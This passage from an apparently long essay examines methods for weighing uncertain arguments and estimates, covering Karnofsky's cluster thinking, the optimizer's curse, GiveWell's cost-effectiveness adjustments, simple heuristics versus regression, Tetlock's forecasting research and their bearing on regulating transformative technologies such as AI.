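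Sometimes nobody has thought of an action's largest effects. Karnofsky expects this of most charitable giving, and it seems at least as likely for a technology without precedent. Listing foreseen outcomes is then of limited use, but he thinks expert opinion often indicates which conclusion the undiscovered arguments will support. Experts are a weaker guide to transformative technology because their instincts come from earlier technologies. Karnofsky also thinks that people who break common-sense moral rules tend to cause harm they did not foresee.

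Another argument draws a comparison with people who know their judgment is impaired. A drunk man who thinks of a persuasive reason to jump from a height could discount it to allow for the drink, but he would choose the discount with the same impaired judgment. He is safer with a fixed limit on how far any clever argument can move him from normal behaviour. Karnofsky grants that the comparison is weaker for people who do reason better than others, but notes that it's easy to overestimate one's own reasoning.

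People have also used one overriding goal to excuse terrible acts, and Karnofsky cites extremely damaging actions that people justified by Marxist reasoning. He accepts that a good end sometimes justifies harmful means. But the worse the means, the more stable the case for the end has to be, and a larger claimed benefit is no substitute. This is only a partial defence, since a committed Marxist may be just as overconfident about how stable his case is. (Karnofsky adds that successful forecasters tend to combine models too, like the "foxes" in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research.)

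Several commenters thought the cap could itself do harm. Robert Wiblin imagined a donor who believes nothing exists beyond the solar system. She gives a space-colonisation charity top marks for potential impact but chooses another charity on other grounds. Scientists then discover that the universe is 10²² times larger than she thought, but her decision stays the same because the charity already had top marks. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking fails less often than sequence thinking but fails where the stakes are highest, so it may improve the typical result but lower the average. Karnofsky replied that leaving the decision unchanged could be quite rational. That seems right if the donor has no idea whether the charity affects colonisation, but a factor of 10²² is very hard to ignore if she has reasonable evidence that it does.

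Nick Beckstead argued that an uncertain but grave worry should be able to outweigh several certain but trivial ones. In his example, if someone can imagine how an action might cause a nuclear meltdown, that should matter more than whether the action is rude or breaks company policy. Karnofsky answered that certainty sets only an upper limit on an argument's weight. A moderately certain argument can count heavily if the stakes are high, and only extremely uncertain arguments must carry little weight. A cluster thinker can therefore give a lot of weight to a well-supported 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. She will disagree with a sequence thinker mainly when the 10 per cent estimate has little support.

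Combining many arguments can also make rationalisation easier. Someone with ten arguments for a view can lose one and reply that nine remain, and critics rarely have the patience to refute them all. Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes rationalisation for sound cluster thinking, and vice versa.

### Why keep sequence thinking?

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for the final choice, but he believes the world has a greater shortage of sequence thinking. In his view, most people already defer too much to what seems normal. Sequence thinking lets people set aside conventional wisdom and follow an argument through explicit steps, so it can produce ideas that a cluster thinker would have dismissed early. Karnofsky at first resisted several ideas he later thought extremely important, including the advantages of giving to poor countries over rich ones, because he had underestimated how much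 research lay behind what looked like naive logic.

Explicit steps also make disagreement more productive. A critic can dispute a figure for the cost of a vaccine, but has little to respond to when someone finds no fault in an argument and still gives it hardly any weight. Karnofsky says he sometimes does this himself. He finds that people who rely on sequence thinking ask naive questions about an unfamiliar subject but eventually understand it more deeply than cluster thinkers, who tend to hold sensible views from the start and improve less with study.

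He therefore uses sequence thinking to explore and cluster thinking to decide, with an exception for promising new ideas. Even an idea that is probably flawed can be worth backing if trying it will reveal its faults and doesn't crowd out something better. He and his colleagues started GiveWell this way, expecting to be wrong about much of what they then believed. But this approach depends on being able to learn from mistakes and try again, which a government may not be able to do once it has released a dangerous technology.

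### A formula for combining estimates

Karnofsky (2014) begins *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* with two bets. One pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads. The other pays $100 if a business he knows little about goes public, which he guesses has a 50 per cent chance of happening. Both have an expected value of $50, but he could easily learn something that would change his estimate for the second bet.

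To represent this difference, he asks what each model would give if someone corrected its mistakes and added whatever it leaves out. Call the present estimate from model i eᵢ. The corrected estimate might be higher or lower, and its standard deviation uᵢ measures how far from eᵢ it is likely to be. The combined estimate is then

(sum of eᵢ/uᵢ²) ÷ (sum of 1/uᵢ²).

Each model has a weight of 1/u², where u is its uncertainty, so a model with ten times the uncertainty gets a hundredth of the weight. Karnofsky derives this from normal distributions (bell curves) with uncorrelated errors. Colin Rust noted in a comment on the earlier post that the distributions don't have to be normal. As long as the errors are uncorrelated and have finite variances, no other weighted average has a smaller variance.

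One of the models can be a prior, meaning what someone expected before seeing the new calculation. Suppose a funder expects a typical project to be worth 1, with a standard deviation of 1. An analyst then claims that a new project is worth far more.

| Analyst's estimate | Its standard deviation | Combined estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 1.001 |
| 1,000 | 10 | about 10.9 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | about 1,001 |
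| 1 billion | 1 billion | barely above 1 |

The top row shows sandboxing as Karnofsky describes it. The analyst claims a thousandfold improvement, and the funder's estimate hardly moves. In the second row, the same claim has more support, so it gets more weight. In the third row, the claim is a million times larger, a billionfold improvement, but its standard deviation is still 1,000. The weight on the analyst's model is still only about one in a million, but a millionth of a billion is 1,000, so the doubtful model dominates.

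When the standard deviation u is large, the combined estimate is roughly 1 + e/u², so the cap holds only if u grows at least as fast as the square root of the claim e. To keep a claim of one billion from raising the estimate above 2, u must be at least about 31,600.

Most speculative claims easily meet this condition. An analyst who puts a project's value at one billion, give or take 31,600, is claiming to be accurate to about 3 parts in 100,000. If she admits she could be wrong by a factor of ten, u is at least comparable to e, and larger claims raise the funder's estimate less than smaller ones. When u equals e, a claim of 10 raises the estimate to 1.09, while a claim of 1,000 raises it only to 1.001.

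However, the formula does not require u to grow in this way. Someone has to choose u, and may do so with the same poor judgment that produced the estimate. Karnofsky assumed in earlier work that the error is about as large as the estimate itself, and *Model Stability in Intervention Assessment* criticises this assumption for deciding the question in advance. Every estimate then lies one standard deviation above zero, so no evidence could show with high probability that a project is much better than average. The post also argues that Karnofsky's adjustment penalises unusual estimates too heavily. A serious argument that one project is a thousand times better than the norm is some evidence that such projects exist, and the adjustment ignores this.

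### What this does to Pascal's mugging

Karnofsky uses his framework to argue against reasoning that he says he has seen people follow. A donor hears that her gift will save the equivalent of 10⁵⁰ lives. She is confused by the claim and doesn't feel confident enough to put its probability below one in a million, so she ends up certain of something astonishing, that the gift will save at least 10⁴⁴ lives in expectation.

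He would treat her estimate as so uncertain that the corrected figure could lie almost anywhere from about zero to 10⁴⁹ lives. An estimate that vague barely changes what she already believes about charitable gifts, or about handing money to strangers. She can therefore refuse the mugger without first assigning his promise an absurdly small probability. This also explains why paying the mugger seems so obviously foolish, and why it would seem less foolish if the odds were precise and reliable.

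But Karnofsky also writes that he would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is. The expected number of lives saved is always 10, so he will let a tiny probability determine his choice if he trusts it. His method protects people from badly supported long shots but doesn't prevent fanaticism when the odds are known, as they are for the dying woman with the devil's tickets.

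### Models that overlap or contradict each other

The simple formula gives too much weight to models that tend to make the same errors. Suppose two models value a project at 10, a third values it at 1, and all three have a standard deviation of 1. If their errors are treated as uncorrelated, the combined estimate is 7. If the first two are versions of the same model, they should count as one, and the estimate is 5.5. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, it is about 5.7. Rust's general version of the formula replaces the separate uncertainties with a matrix that also records how each pair of errors varies together. The mathematics is routine, but someone has to estimate the correlations, and two experts who seem to agree independently may have learned from the same teacher.

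An informal method can guard against the same error. tlevin, who writes about AI policy, describes in *tlevin's quick takes* keeping a spreadsheet of the arguments for a decision, with a weight for each. When a new adviser gave an opinion, tlevin could check whether the spreadsheet already had the adviser's argument and, if so, raise its weight slightly or not at all.

Contradictory models are a more basic difficulty. Beckstead asked what happens if one model gives 1,000 with a standard deviation of 10 and another gives 10,000 with a standard deviation of 100. The formula gives about 1,089, which is nine standard deviations above the lower estimate and 89 below the higher one, so it is practically impossible under either model. Karnofsky defended the answer, arguing that the lower estimate is much more precise. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another commenter, argued that when two models with such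 small standard deviations disagree so badly, people should conclude that one of them is wrong and recheck their assumptions.

Beckstead's alternative was to give each model a probability of being right and take the weighted average of their values. With even odds, the example comes to 5,500. This method doesn't cap any model's influence, so a 1 per cent chance that a model is right when it values something at one billion adds 10 million to the result. Karnofsky agreed that the method is correct when the models are rival hypotheses and only one can be true. He meant his formula for partial, overlapping views of the same question, like several imperfect measurements of one length.

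That concession matters a great deal for transformative technology. A cost estimate and an expert's opinion may well measure the same thing, but "AI is an ordinary product" and "AI will transform society" look much more like rival hypotheses. If a regulator gives the second even a modest probability, its enormous stakes can dominate the average, much as they do in an ordinary expected-value calculation. She can still sandbox it if she thinks her probability is too unstable to use, but then she is relying on the informal argument for cluster thinking, not on the formula.

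### Fat tails and the smallpox objection

Karnofsky's worked example used distributions with very fat tails, which give extreme values a substantial probability, instead of bell curves. He reported medians, the middle values, although expected value requires means. Cotton-Barratt complained that this would mislead readers, and Karnofsky added a warning and published both the medians and the means. The most speculative of his three models had a median of 22,545 and a mean of about 156 billion. The combination of all three had a median of 961 and a mean of 5,289, so the cap worked in this example even for the mean. The cap can fail for other distributions. Cotton-Barratt showed that, under Karnofsky's combination method, adding a nearly uninformative model can fatten the tail of the result and raise its mean without limit.

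Thin tails lead to a different problem. Karnofsky's earlier posts illustrated his argument with a normal prior for the value of charitable projects, and critics replied that such a prior would rule out successes that have actually happened. If projects average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that one is worth more than 8 is about one in 800 billion. Smallpox eradication did far more good than that relative to typical spending, so someone who held this prior would have to conclude that the historical record was a hoax. The critics added that preventing human extinction would be immensely valuable if humanity has a long future, and that tracking dangerous asteroids is a fairly cheap way to reduce the risk. A person who is sure that no project can be so valuable would have to draw the strange conclusion, from a prior about charities, that humanity has no long future.

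Karnofsky replied that his argument doesn't depend on thin tails, since a nearly uninformative estimate will hardly change any reasonably informative prior. He also distinguished the value of an outcome from the expected value of an action. If a naive investor makes a hundred investments, several may gain enormously even though each was a bad bet when he made it, so great successes don't prove that anyone could have picked them out beforehand. This is enough to defend the claim that weak arguments deserve little weight. But the asteroid example is about what people could know in advance, so a sensible prior has to allow that some projects have enormous expected value and that good evidence can identify them.

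### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to lead to disappointment, even when each estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is probably too high. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. The forum entry *Optimizer’s curse* reproduces their illustration, in which three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so the person who chooses that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. With thirty such options, the expected disappointment is about 2. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction revised some of the original figures but confirmed that the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart.

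The curse especially affects anyone who searches many causes for the one with the largest stakes, because the estimates with the most room for error are the most likely to rank first.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior before ranking the options. Suppose that programmes of a certain kind are worth 5 on average, with a standard deviation of 3. Programme A has an estimate of 10 with a standard deviation of 2, and Programme B has an estimate of 15 with a standard deviation of 10. Averaging each estimate with the prior, weighted by precision, lowers A to about 8.5 and B to about 5.8, which reverses their order. If both estimates had been equally uncertain, the correction would have lowered them without changing their order.

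A funder with records of many similar programmes can estimate the prior from the spread of their results. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper and one of Gelman's from the following year both used this kind of method, called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. A funder without such records needs another source for the prior. Luke Muehlhauser, then a researcher on AI risk, called the Bayesian solution "straightforward", but Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019), by a former GiveWell analyst, argues that it is usually unworkable for philanthropists. They seldom have past estimates to compare with measured results, and many of the causes they care about are new.

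The post is equally sceptical of Karnofsky's suggestion that people can draw a prior from intuition. When estimating the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain on a computer in his lifetime, the writer first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He doubts that such a number should be treated like a well-measured probability. He recommends using several models, funding projects whose results people can observe, and learning more about the subject. These suggestions are sensible, but a funder who has to choose today will still rely on some implicit judgment about which estimates to distrust.

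### What GiveWell does

GiveWell described its approach in December 2023 in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*. Its models multiply the size of a problem by the effect of a programme, divide by the cost, and express the result as a multiple of the good done by giving poor households cash. GiveWell tries to correct each input before using it. For example, one trial of deworming found that treated children earned 10 per cent more as adults. Nobody had replicated the result, and it seemed too large given the modest effects on schooling, so GiveWell cut it by 87 per cent. It left the trial results for seasonal malaria medicine largely unadjusted because their quality was high.

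Noah Haber, a winner of GiveWell's contest for criticism of its work, had proposed a stricter rule, under which GiveWell would simulate the range of possible results for each programme and rank programmes by a pessimistic figure such as the 20th percentile. GiveWell replied that this would penalise uncertain programmes twice, since it had already reduced the doubtful inputs. It also finds it easier to judge whether an effect on income is plausible than whether a final cost-effectiveness figure is. It agreed to publish ranges more often. In one simplified model of a bed-net campaign in Uganda, GiveWell's best guess was that the campaign was 18 times as good as giving cash, with a 25th percentile of 7 and a 75th percentile of 27.

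Correcting inputs works only if someone notices which ones need it. GiveWell found that it had reduced its estimate of the value of bed nets by 59 per cent in Chad to account for mosquitoes' resistance to insecticide, but by only 14 per cent in neighbouring Nigeria. The underlying tests were so noisy that results within many countries ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. GiveWell concluded that it might have been sending too little money to Chad.

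Neither method helps when a model omits something important, because a simulation can vary only the factors included in it. GiveWell therefore also asks whether experts are enthusiastic about a programme, whether the account of how it works is convincing, and whether the people running it have a good record. It doesn't always convert the answers into the model's units. This is cluster thinking with one perspective weighted well above the others, since GiveWell still calls its cost-effectiveness estimates the most important factor in its decisions. It admits that it has no settled way to weigh the rest. It also can't tell whether its corrections make its estimates more accurate, because it rarely observes the true values.

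### Do partial wins count in AI governance?

People who work on AI governance have a related dispute about policies that are only partial solutions. Some question the use of a policy win if a harder step must also succeed and probably won't. Others answer that the win could matter a great deal even if the harder step fails.

*Bridge Thinking and Wall Thinking*, a 2026 forum post, contrasts wall thinking, in which every extra brick helps, with bridge thinking, in which half a bridge is useless. Its example of bridge thinking is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which openly calls for an international treaty because it believes anything less would be insufficient. The writer's own work on standards for testing AI systems is wall thinking. He has no complete account of how better standards would prevent a disaster, but he expects a mature safety field to need them.

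This contrast only loosely matches the one between cluster thinking and sequence thinking, though some people describe it that way. A sequence thinker can add to her model the case in which the harder step fails. Suppose that mandatory audits of AI developers would be worth 100 if a treaty followed, and that a treaty has a 10 per cent chance. The audits' expected value is 10 if they are useless without a treaty, but 23.5 if they would still be worth 15 without one. More than half of that 23.5 comes from the case in which the treaty fails. If the bridge thinker is making a mistake, it is that she leaves out a route to success. Karnofsky's warning about missing parameters covers the opposite error, in which a plan looks too good because someone forgot a condition.

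She may not be making a mistake. One commenter on the post argued that what matters is how much each additional effort reduces the risk from the present position. If researchers could make little progress until they had much better tools for inspecting AI systems, small improvements in today's tools would do almost nothing, but further work would reduce the risk steadily once the good tools existed. The same policy can therefore be part of an all-or-nothing effort now and an incremental one later. A partial win could also make the harder step less likely, for instance if legislators decided that audits had solved the problem.

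There is little evidence about which strategy works in politics. tlevin has the impression that effective people in Washington tend to look for small wins that are good in themselves, and worries that radical proposals can make their supporters look unreasonable, but knows of little systematic evidence on either side. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* recommends plans that would still work if two of their three conditions failed. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding, a plan that needs only one succeeds seven times in eight, compared with one time in eight for a plan that needs all three. These figures assume that the conditions fail independently, but a single cause, such as a race between developers, could make all three fail.

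## When does one good reason predict better than many?

Combining several estimates protects a decision-maker from a single bad one, but more information doesn't always improve a prediction. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that rules that ignore most of the evidence often predict about as well as statistical methods that use all of it, and sometimes better. Someone who favours the dominant-factor approach can cite these results if her decision is similar enough to those the psychologists studied.

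### Three ways to use the same cues

Suppose someone has to say which of two German cities is larger, and all she has is a few facts about each, such as whether it has a football team in the top league. Psychologists call such facts cues. One way to use them is take-the-best, a rule that Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, break into three parts:

- Search: look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the most reliable.
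- Stop: end the search at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
- Decide: choose the city that this cue favours.

If the cities are alike on every cue, she guesses. A cue's validity is the share of its inferences that are correct. If 100 pairs of cities differ on the football cue, and the city with the team is larger in 87 of them, the validity is 0.87. Take-the-best is a lexicographic rule because it uses the next cue only to break a tie, and officials can rank policies in the same way.

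Tallying counts the cues in favour of each city and chooses the city with more, ignoring the differences in reliability. Multiple regression, the standard statistical method, gives every cue its own weight. It picks the weights that fit the known cases most closely, allowing for overlap between cues, and then adds up the weighted cues.

These methods can disagree. Suppose city A has a football team, while city B has an exhibition centre and is a state capital. If football is the most valid cue, take-the-best chooses A without using the other cues. Tallying chooses B by two to one. Regression could choose either, depending on the weights.

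### The contest on 20 data sets

Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran the best-known comparison in 1999. They used 20 data sets on subjects such as house prices, the sleep of mammals and dropout rates in Chicago high schools. Each method predicted which of two objects scored higher, first on the cases used to set it up and then on cases held back. Todd and Gigerenzer (2000), in *Simple heuristics*, report the average accuracy of each method, and guessing would score about 50 per cent.

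| Method | Cues used, on average | Correct on known cases | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |
| One cue at a time, in random order | 2.2 | 69% | 65% |

Regression fit the known cases best but predicted the new ones less accurately than both take-the-best and tallying. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall asking audiences to guess the result beforehand. Experienced decision theorists expected take-the-best to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse than regression, and nobody expected it to win.

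A lead of three points is still small, and the contest put regression at some disadvantage. The researchers had turned every measurement into a yes-or-no cue by splitting it at the median, so a house slightly larger than the median counted the same as a mansion. This removed detail that regression can use but take-the-best mostly can't.

Relying on one reason picked at random predicts worse than tallying, as the bottom row of the table shows. Take-the-best succeeds because it uses past cases to determine which reason to check first.

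### Equal weights

Earlier evidence for tallying comes from *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979). Dawes called a weighted sum "improper" if its weights were not chosen to fit the data best. The weights might be equal, intuitive or even random. He compared such sums with regression and with human judges by the correlation between prediction and outcome, which is 0 for a useless prediction and 1 for a perfect one.

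| What they predicted | Cases | Human judges | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades at Illinois | 90 students | 0.33 and 0.37 (two groups) | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 111 students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights predicted better than the average judge every time, and better than regression for both groups of students. Regression did better for the psychiatric patients, where there was far more data. Dawes reports that regression needs about 15 or 20 cases per cue before its weights predict better than equal ones. The psychiatric data had 78 patients for each of 11 test scores, while the Illinois data had only nine students per cue.

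Gigerenzer and Brighton point out that Dawes tested regression, but not equal weights, on new cases. This probably matters little, because equal weights have hardly anything to fit beyond the direction of each cue. The later comparisons on 20 data sets tested both methods on new cases.

Dawes argues that the human judges did badly because experts are good at choosing and coding relevant information but poor at combining it. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features of each, and rated its overall severity. The overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did. A committee that surveys every consideration and then forms an overall impression may therefore be wasting much of what it knows, and would often do better to write down its considerations and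 add them up.

Dawes also describes a study in which 43 bank loan officers used five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. On average, they classified 74 per cent of the firms correctly. Regression was right about 78 per cent of the time in other studies of the same task, and the ratio of assets to liabilities alone was more accurate than either, at 80 per cent. But Dawes chose that ratio after the outcomes were known, and a loan officer at the time would have had to know which of the five to trust.

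### Why ignoring information can help

The usual explanation divides a method's errors into bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains on average because the method is too rigid to match the truth. Variance is the error that comes from the particular cases the method learned from, and it would be different with another sample. For squared errors, the total is the square of the bias plus the variance, plus noise that no method could predict.

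Suppose the correct weights for two cues are 0.6 and 0.4. Someone who gives each cue a weight of 0.5 gets the first weight wrong by 0.1, a squared error of 0.01, however many cases she sees. Regression has no bias here, but with a small sample its estimate might typically miss by 0.2, a squared error of 0.04, so equal weights are the better choice. Quadrupling the sample halves regression's typical error to 0.1, which makes the two methods equally accurate. With sixteen times the original sample, regression typically misses by only 0.05, a squared error of 0.0025, and is much more accurate than equal weights.

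A regression overfits when it follows chance patterns in a small sample too closely. Brighton and Gigerenzer (2015) think researchers worry so much about bias that they forget variance, a habit they call the "bias bias". One of their examples is a rule that treats customers as lost after nine months without a purchase. The rule is crude, but it requires estimating only one number.

Slightly wrong weights also reduce accuracy less than one might expect. If two cues are unrelated, a score that counts the first cue double and a score that counts the second double still have a correlation of 0.80. Dawes calls this a flat maximum, meaning that many sets of weights near the best one give nearly the same predictions. Getting a cue's direction wrong is much more serious, because a cue that should count in favour then counts against.

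Whether one reason predicts better than many depends a good deal on sample size. Parpart, Jones and Love, in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, reanalysed the data on house prices, which had ten cues. Take-the-best predicted better than regression after learning from 20 comparisons between houses, but regression predicted better after 100. The simple rule's advantage therefore depends partly on data being scarce. This is encouraging for anyone facing a new technology, though they may have no past cases to learn from.

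### When can the other cues outvote the first?

The first cue that distinguishes the options always picks the same option as a weighted sum of all the cues if each weight is larger than all the later weights added together. Suppose three yes-or-no cues have weights of 4, 2 and 1. If the first cue favours city A, the other two can add at most 3 to city B's score, so A still wins. With weights of 3, 2 and 2, they can add 4, and B can win. Psychologists call weights like 4, 2 and 1 noncompensatory, because good scores on the minor cues cannot make up for a bad score on a major one.

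The guarantee holds only for yes-or-no cues. Suppose the cues are measurements between 0 and 1, again with weights of 4, 2 and 1. If A is ahead by 0.1 on the first cue and B is ahead by 1 on the second, A gains 0.4 from the first and B gains 2 from the second, so the weighted sum favors B. A rule that stops at the first cue would choose A because of a trivial difference.

Şimşek's *Linear Decision Rule as Aspiration for Simple Decision Heuristics* (2013) examined how common noncompensatory weights are in 51 data sets from fields including medicine, economics, ecology and sport. Şimşek converted the cues to yes-or-no form and fitted many weighted sums to each data set. On average only 17 per cent of the sums had noncompensatory weights, and in 32 of the data sets fewer than 1 per cent did. Yet the first cue that distinguished two objects usually agreed with the full sum, with a median agreement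 rate of 96 per cent for yes-or-no cues and 85 per cent for the original measurements.

Both results can be true, as an example with cue weights of 3, 2 and 2 shows. When the first cue favours A, each of the other two can favour A, favour B or be tied, which makes nine combinations. The choice changes to B only when both of the other cues favour B. Real cues also tend to agree with one another. In about half the pairs with yes-or-no cues, one object was at least as good as the other on every cue, so no set of positive weights could have changed the choice. With the original measurements, this happened in about a quarter of the pairs.

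Şimşek cautions that the study took the order and direction of the cues from the fitted sum, so it shows that one-reason rules can match the sum when they have the right order, but not whether they will find it. The one-reason rule also did badly on some data sets. In the worst one, with the original measurements, it was about half as accurate as the sum.

Cues may not agree about a disputed policy. People argue about powerful technologies because the considerations conflict. A technology that scored well on safety, growth and fairness would win under any method, whether it used one reason or many.

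### Is it better to ignore a cue or to trust it less?

Gigerenzer and Brighton treat the success of simple rules as evidence that more information can make predictions worse. Parpart and colleagues disagree, arguing that regression predicts worse than simple rules when it relies too heavily on a small sample. Their remedy is to give the sample less weight instead of ignoring part of it.

Parpart and colleagues make a Bayesian argument. A Bayesian starts with a prior about the weights and adjusts it as cases come in. Suppose she knows the direction of each cue but otherwise expects every weight to be close to zero. If this expectation is weak, the data soon outweigh it and she ends up with something like ordinary regression. As it gets stronger, her estimated weights shrink towards zero. But the choice between two cities depends on the ratios of the weights, and Parpart and colleagues prove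 that these all approach one. In the limit of an infinitely strong prior, she weights every cue equally, which is tallying.

Take-the-best needs a different prior, about the overlap between cues. As this prior gets stronger, the model adjusts less for the overlap, until it weights each cue only by how well that cue predicts by itself. If the model then follows whichever cue gives the strongest signal, it makes the same choices as take-the-best.

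Parpart and colleagues found that a model with a prior of intermediate strength did best on each of the 20 data sets from the 1999 contest. In the tests of the prior for tallying, this held whether the model was trained on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons. They also found that regression beat tallying when both were given the directions of the cues in advance, so part of tallying's earlier lead must have come from regression getting directions wrong in small samples.

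This is a strong objection to the claim that ignoring information is best in principle. It is weaker as practical advice, because somebody has to choose the strength of the prior before testing shows which strength is best. Şimşek's study indicates the realistic benefit. It used regression that shrinks its weights, and chose the amount of shrinkage from the training cases alone. This raised average accuracy over ordinary regression by only about 1 percentage point, though by as much as 19 per cent in one data set.

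Parpart and colleagues' result favours a compromise between weighing many considerations and following a dominant one, much like Karnofsky's adjustment of doubtful estimates. A consideration with weak support should count for less, but people who follow a rule that gives it no weight can never learn that it mattered.

### Foxes and hedgehogs

Cities and house prices are relatively easy to predict. Tetlock, whose "foxes" Karnofsky cites, studied forecasts about politics and economics, where surprises are common and theories compete. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) covers 284 people who commented or advised on these subjects for a living, and who made tens of thousands of forecasts over nearly two decades. Typically, they gave a probability for each of three possible outcomes, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same.

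As a group, the experts Tetlock studied did roughly as well as someone who gives all three possible answers equal odds. Fame and qualifications made little difference to their accuracy, but style of thinking mattered. Tetlock used a questionnaire to place them on a scale between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and expect exceptions. Foxes gave more accurate probabilities. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts in their own specialities, where they knew enough to explain away almost anything.

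The foxes' advantage over the hedgehogs does not show that many reasons predict better than one, because hedgehogs don't use take-the-best. Someone using take-the-best starts with the cue that has the best past record and moves to the next if that cue doesn't distinguish between the options. A hedgehog chooses a theory because it seems profound and stretches it to cover every case. Tetlock also compared the experts with simple statistical rules that extended recent trends. These rules come about as close as possible to forecasting from one reason, and they beat both foxes and hedgehogs.

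Defenders of the hedgehogs can object that hedgehogs make bolder forecasts and might be more useful for spotting rare disasters, even if they also raise false alarms. When Tetlock rescored the forecasts to allow for this and for the difficulty of the questions, the gap between the groups narrowed but did not disappear. However, when he asked experts to imagine many detailed scenarios, foxes were more likely to find each one plausible, and their probabilities added up to well over 100 per cent. Anyone who plans for a new technology by writing scenarios should check for the same mistake.

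### What averaging can and cannot fix

A group can combine many considerations even if each member follows only one. When several people estimate a number, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus the average squared distance of their estimates from that average. Suppose three people estimate 40, 50 and 90, and the truth is 70. Their squared errors are 900, 400 and 400, which average about 567. Their estimates average 60, and the squared distances from 60 average about 467. The difference, 100, is the squared error of the group's average. The average is much more accurate than the typical member's estimate because the errors partly cancel.

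If the truth is instead 200, the three people's squared errors average about 20,067. The spread is still 467, so the group's squared error is only slightly lower, at 19,600. The group's squared error is never higher than its members' average, but averaging can't correct an error that everyone shares, and it can do worse than the best member.

Averaging probabilities can also understate the strength of forecasters' combined evidence. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds on an event, and each finds independent evidence that makes it four times as likely as not. Each puts the probability at 80 per cent, so the average is also 80 per cent. But someone who had seen both pieces of evidence would put the odds at 16 to 1, or 94 per cent. If both forecasters had read the same report, 80 per cent would be right. Tetlock's later research team, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by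 the US intelligence agencies, dealt with this by pushing its averages away from 50 per cent. It also gave more weight to people with good records. Both adjustments rely on earlier questions whose answers are known, and most questions in that tournament were settled within about a year.

Progress in AI has been hard for pooled opinion to predict. In a 2022 tournament on long-term risks run by the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the probability that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school-age mathematicians. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records on earlier questions, put it at about 2 per cent, and specialists put it at about 9 per cent. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both achieved gold-medal scores.

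An event with a 2 per cent chance does sometimes happen, but both groups also underestimated AI's progress on widely used tests of mathematics and general knowledge. The specialists came closer than the people with the better general forecasting record, although specialists can also underestimate progress, as Tao did with FrontierMath. These look like shared errors that a larger panel would not have removed.

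A forecaster who only extended the trend in test scores might have done better on some of these questions. This favours using one good reason, but many trends were available in 2022, and it is easy to choose the successful one afterwards. The trend also predicts only scores, which, like the curve for training error, may reveal little about a system's practical abilities and even less about whether society will handle the results well.

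### Without past cases

Using take-the-best requires knowing which cue is most valid, and a cue's validity is the share of its past predictions that were correct. There are no past cases for the long-run effects of an unprecedented technology. A regulator who borrows a validity from nuclear power faces Knight's problem of deciding which cases to group together. If she picks the cue that seems most important, her method may be closer to checking cues in random order, which scored 65 per cent, than to take-the-best.

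Tallying requires less knowledge, because she needs to know only which cues matter and in which direction each points. Dawes recommends this kind of method even when nobody can measure the outcome, as when a university wants to admit students who will flourish over a whole career. He also describes how Denver chose new ammunition for its police in the 1970s. Officials could not agree on how to weigh a bullet's power to stop an attacker against the risks of serious injury and harm to bystanders, so researchers proposed weighting the three equally and asked ballistics experts to rate the bullets on each. The city adopted a bullet that did better on all three than the one its police were using.

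With transformative technology, though, people may disagree about whether a consideration counts for or against a choice. Bostrom's ladder about nanotechnology is largely a series of arguments over whether moving faster makes the world safer or more dangerous. Equal weights cannot help someone who doesn't know whether to count speed as a plus or a minus. The Denver researchers could also rely on experts who had measured what bullets do.

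Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, argue that, other things being equal, greater uncertainty makes simple rules more likely to match or beat complex ones. This is well supported where uncertainty means noisy outcomes and small samples. Under deep uncertainty, nobody may have thought of the right cue, and a simple rule doesn't protect against that. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Simple Heuristics in the Real World* describes studies of personal decisions made under conditions closer to deep uncertainty, such as whether to emigrate or divorce. People who used simple strategies were as satisfied with the results as people who deliberated at length. But satisfaction is a weak test, since people never find out how the other choice would have gone.

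The contests also counted every mistake equally. Critics of Dawes complained that wrongly classifying a patient does harm that a correlation doesn't measure, and he replied that most social choices only require ranking the options. His reply works for admitting students, but not for a decision in which one error could be ruinous. Suppose a technology has a 90 per cent chance of being harmless, and permitting it immediately has a payoff of −1,000 if it turns out to be catastrophic. A rule of always permitting it immediately makes the best choice nine times in ten. With the earlier payoffs for everything else, its expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10. Always approving in stages makes the best choice less often, but its expected value is much higher, at 0.9 × 70 − 0.1 × 20, or 61.

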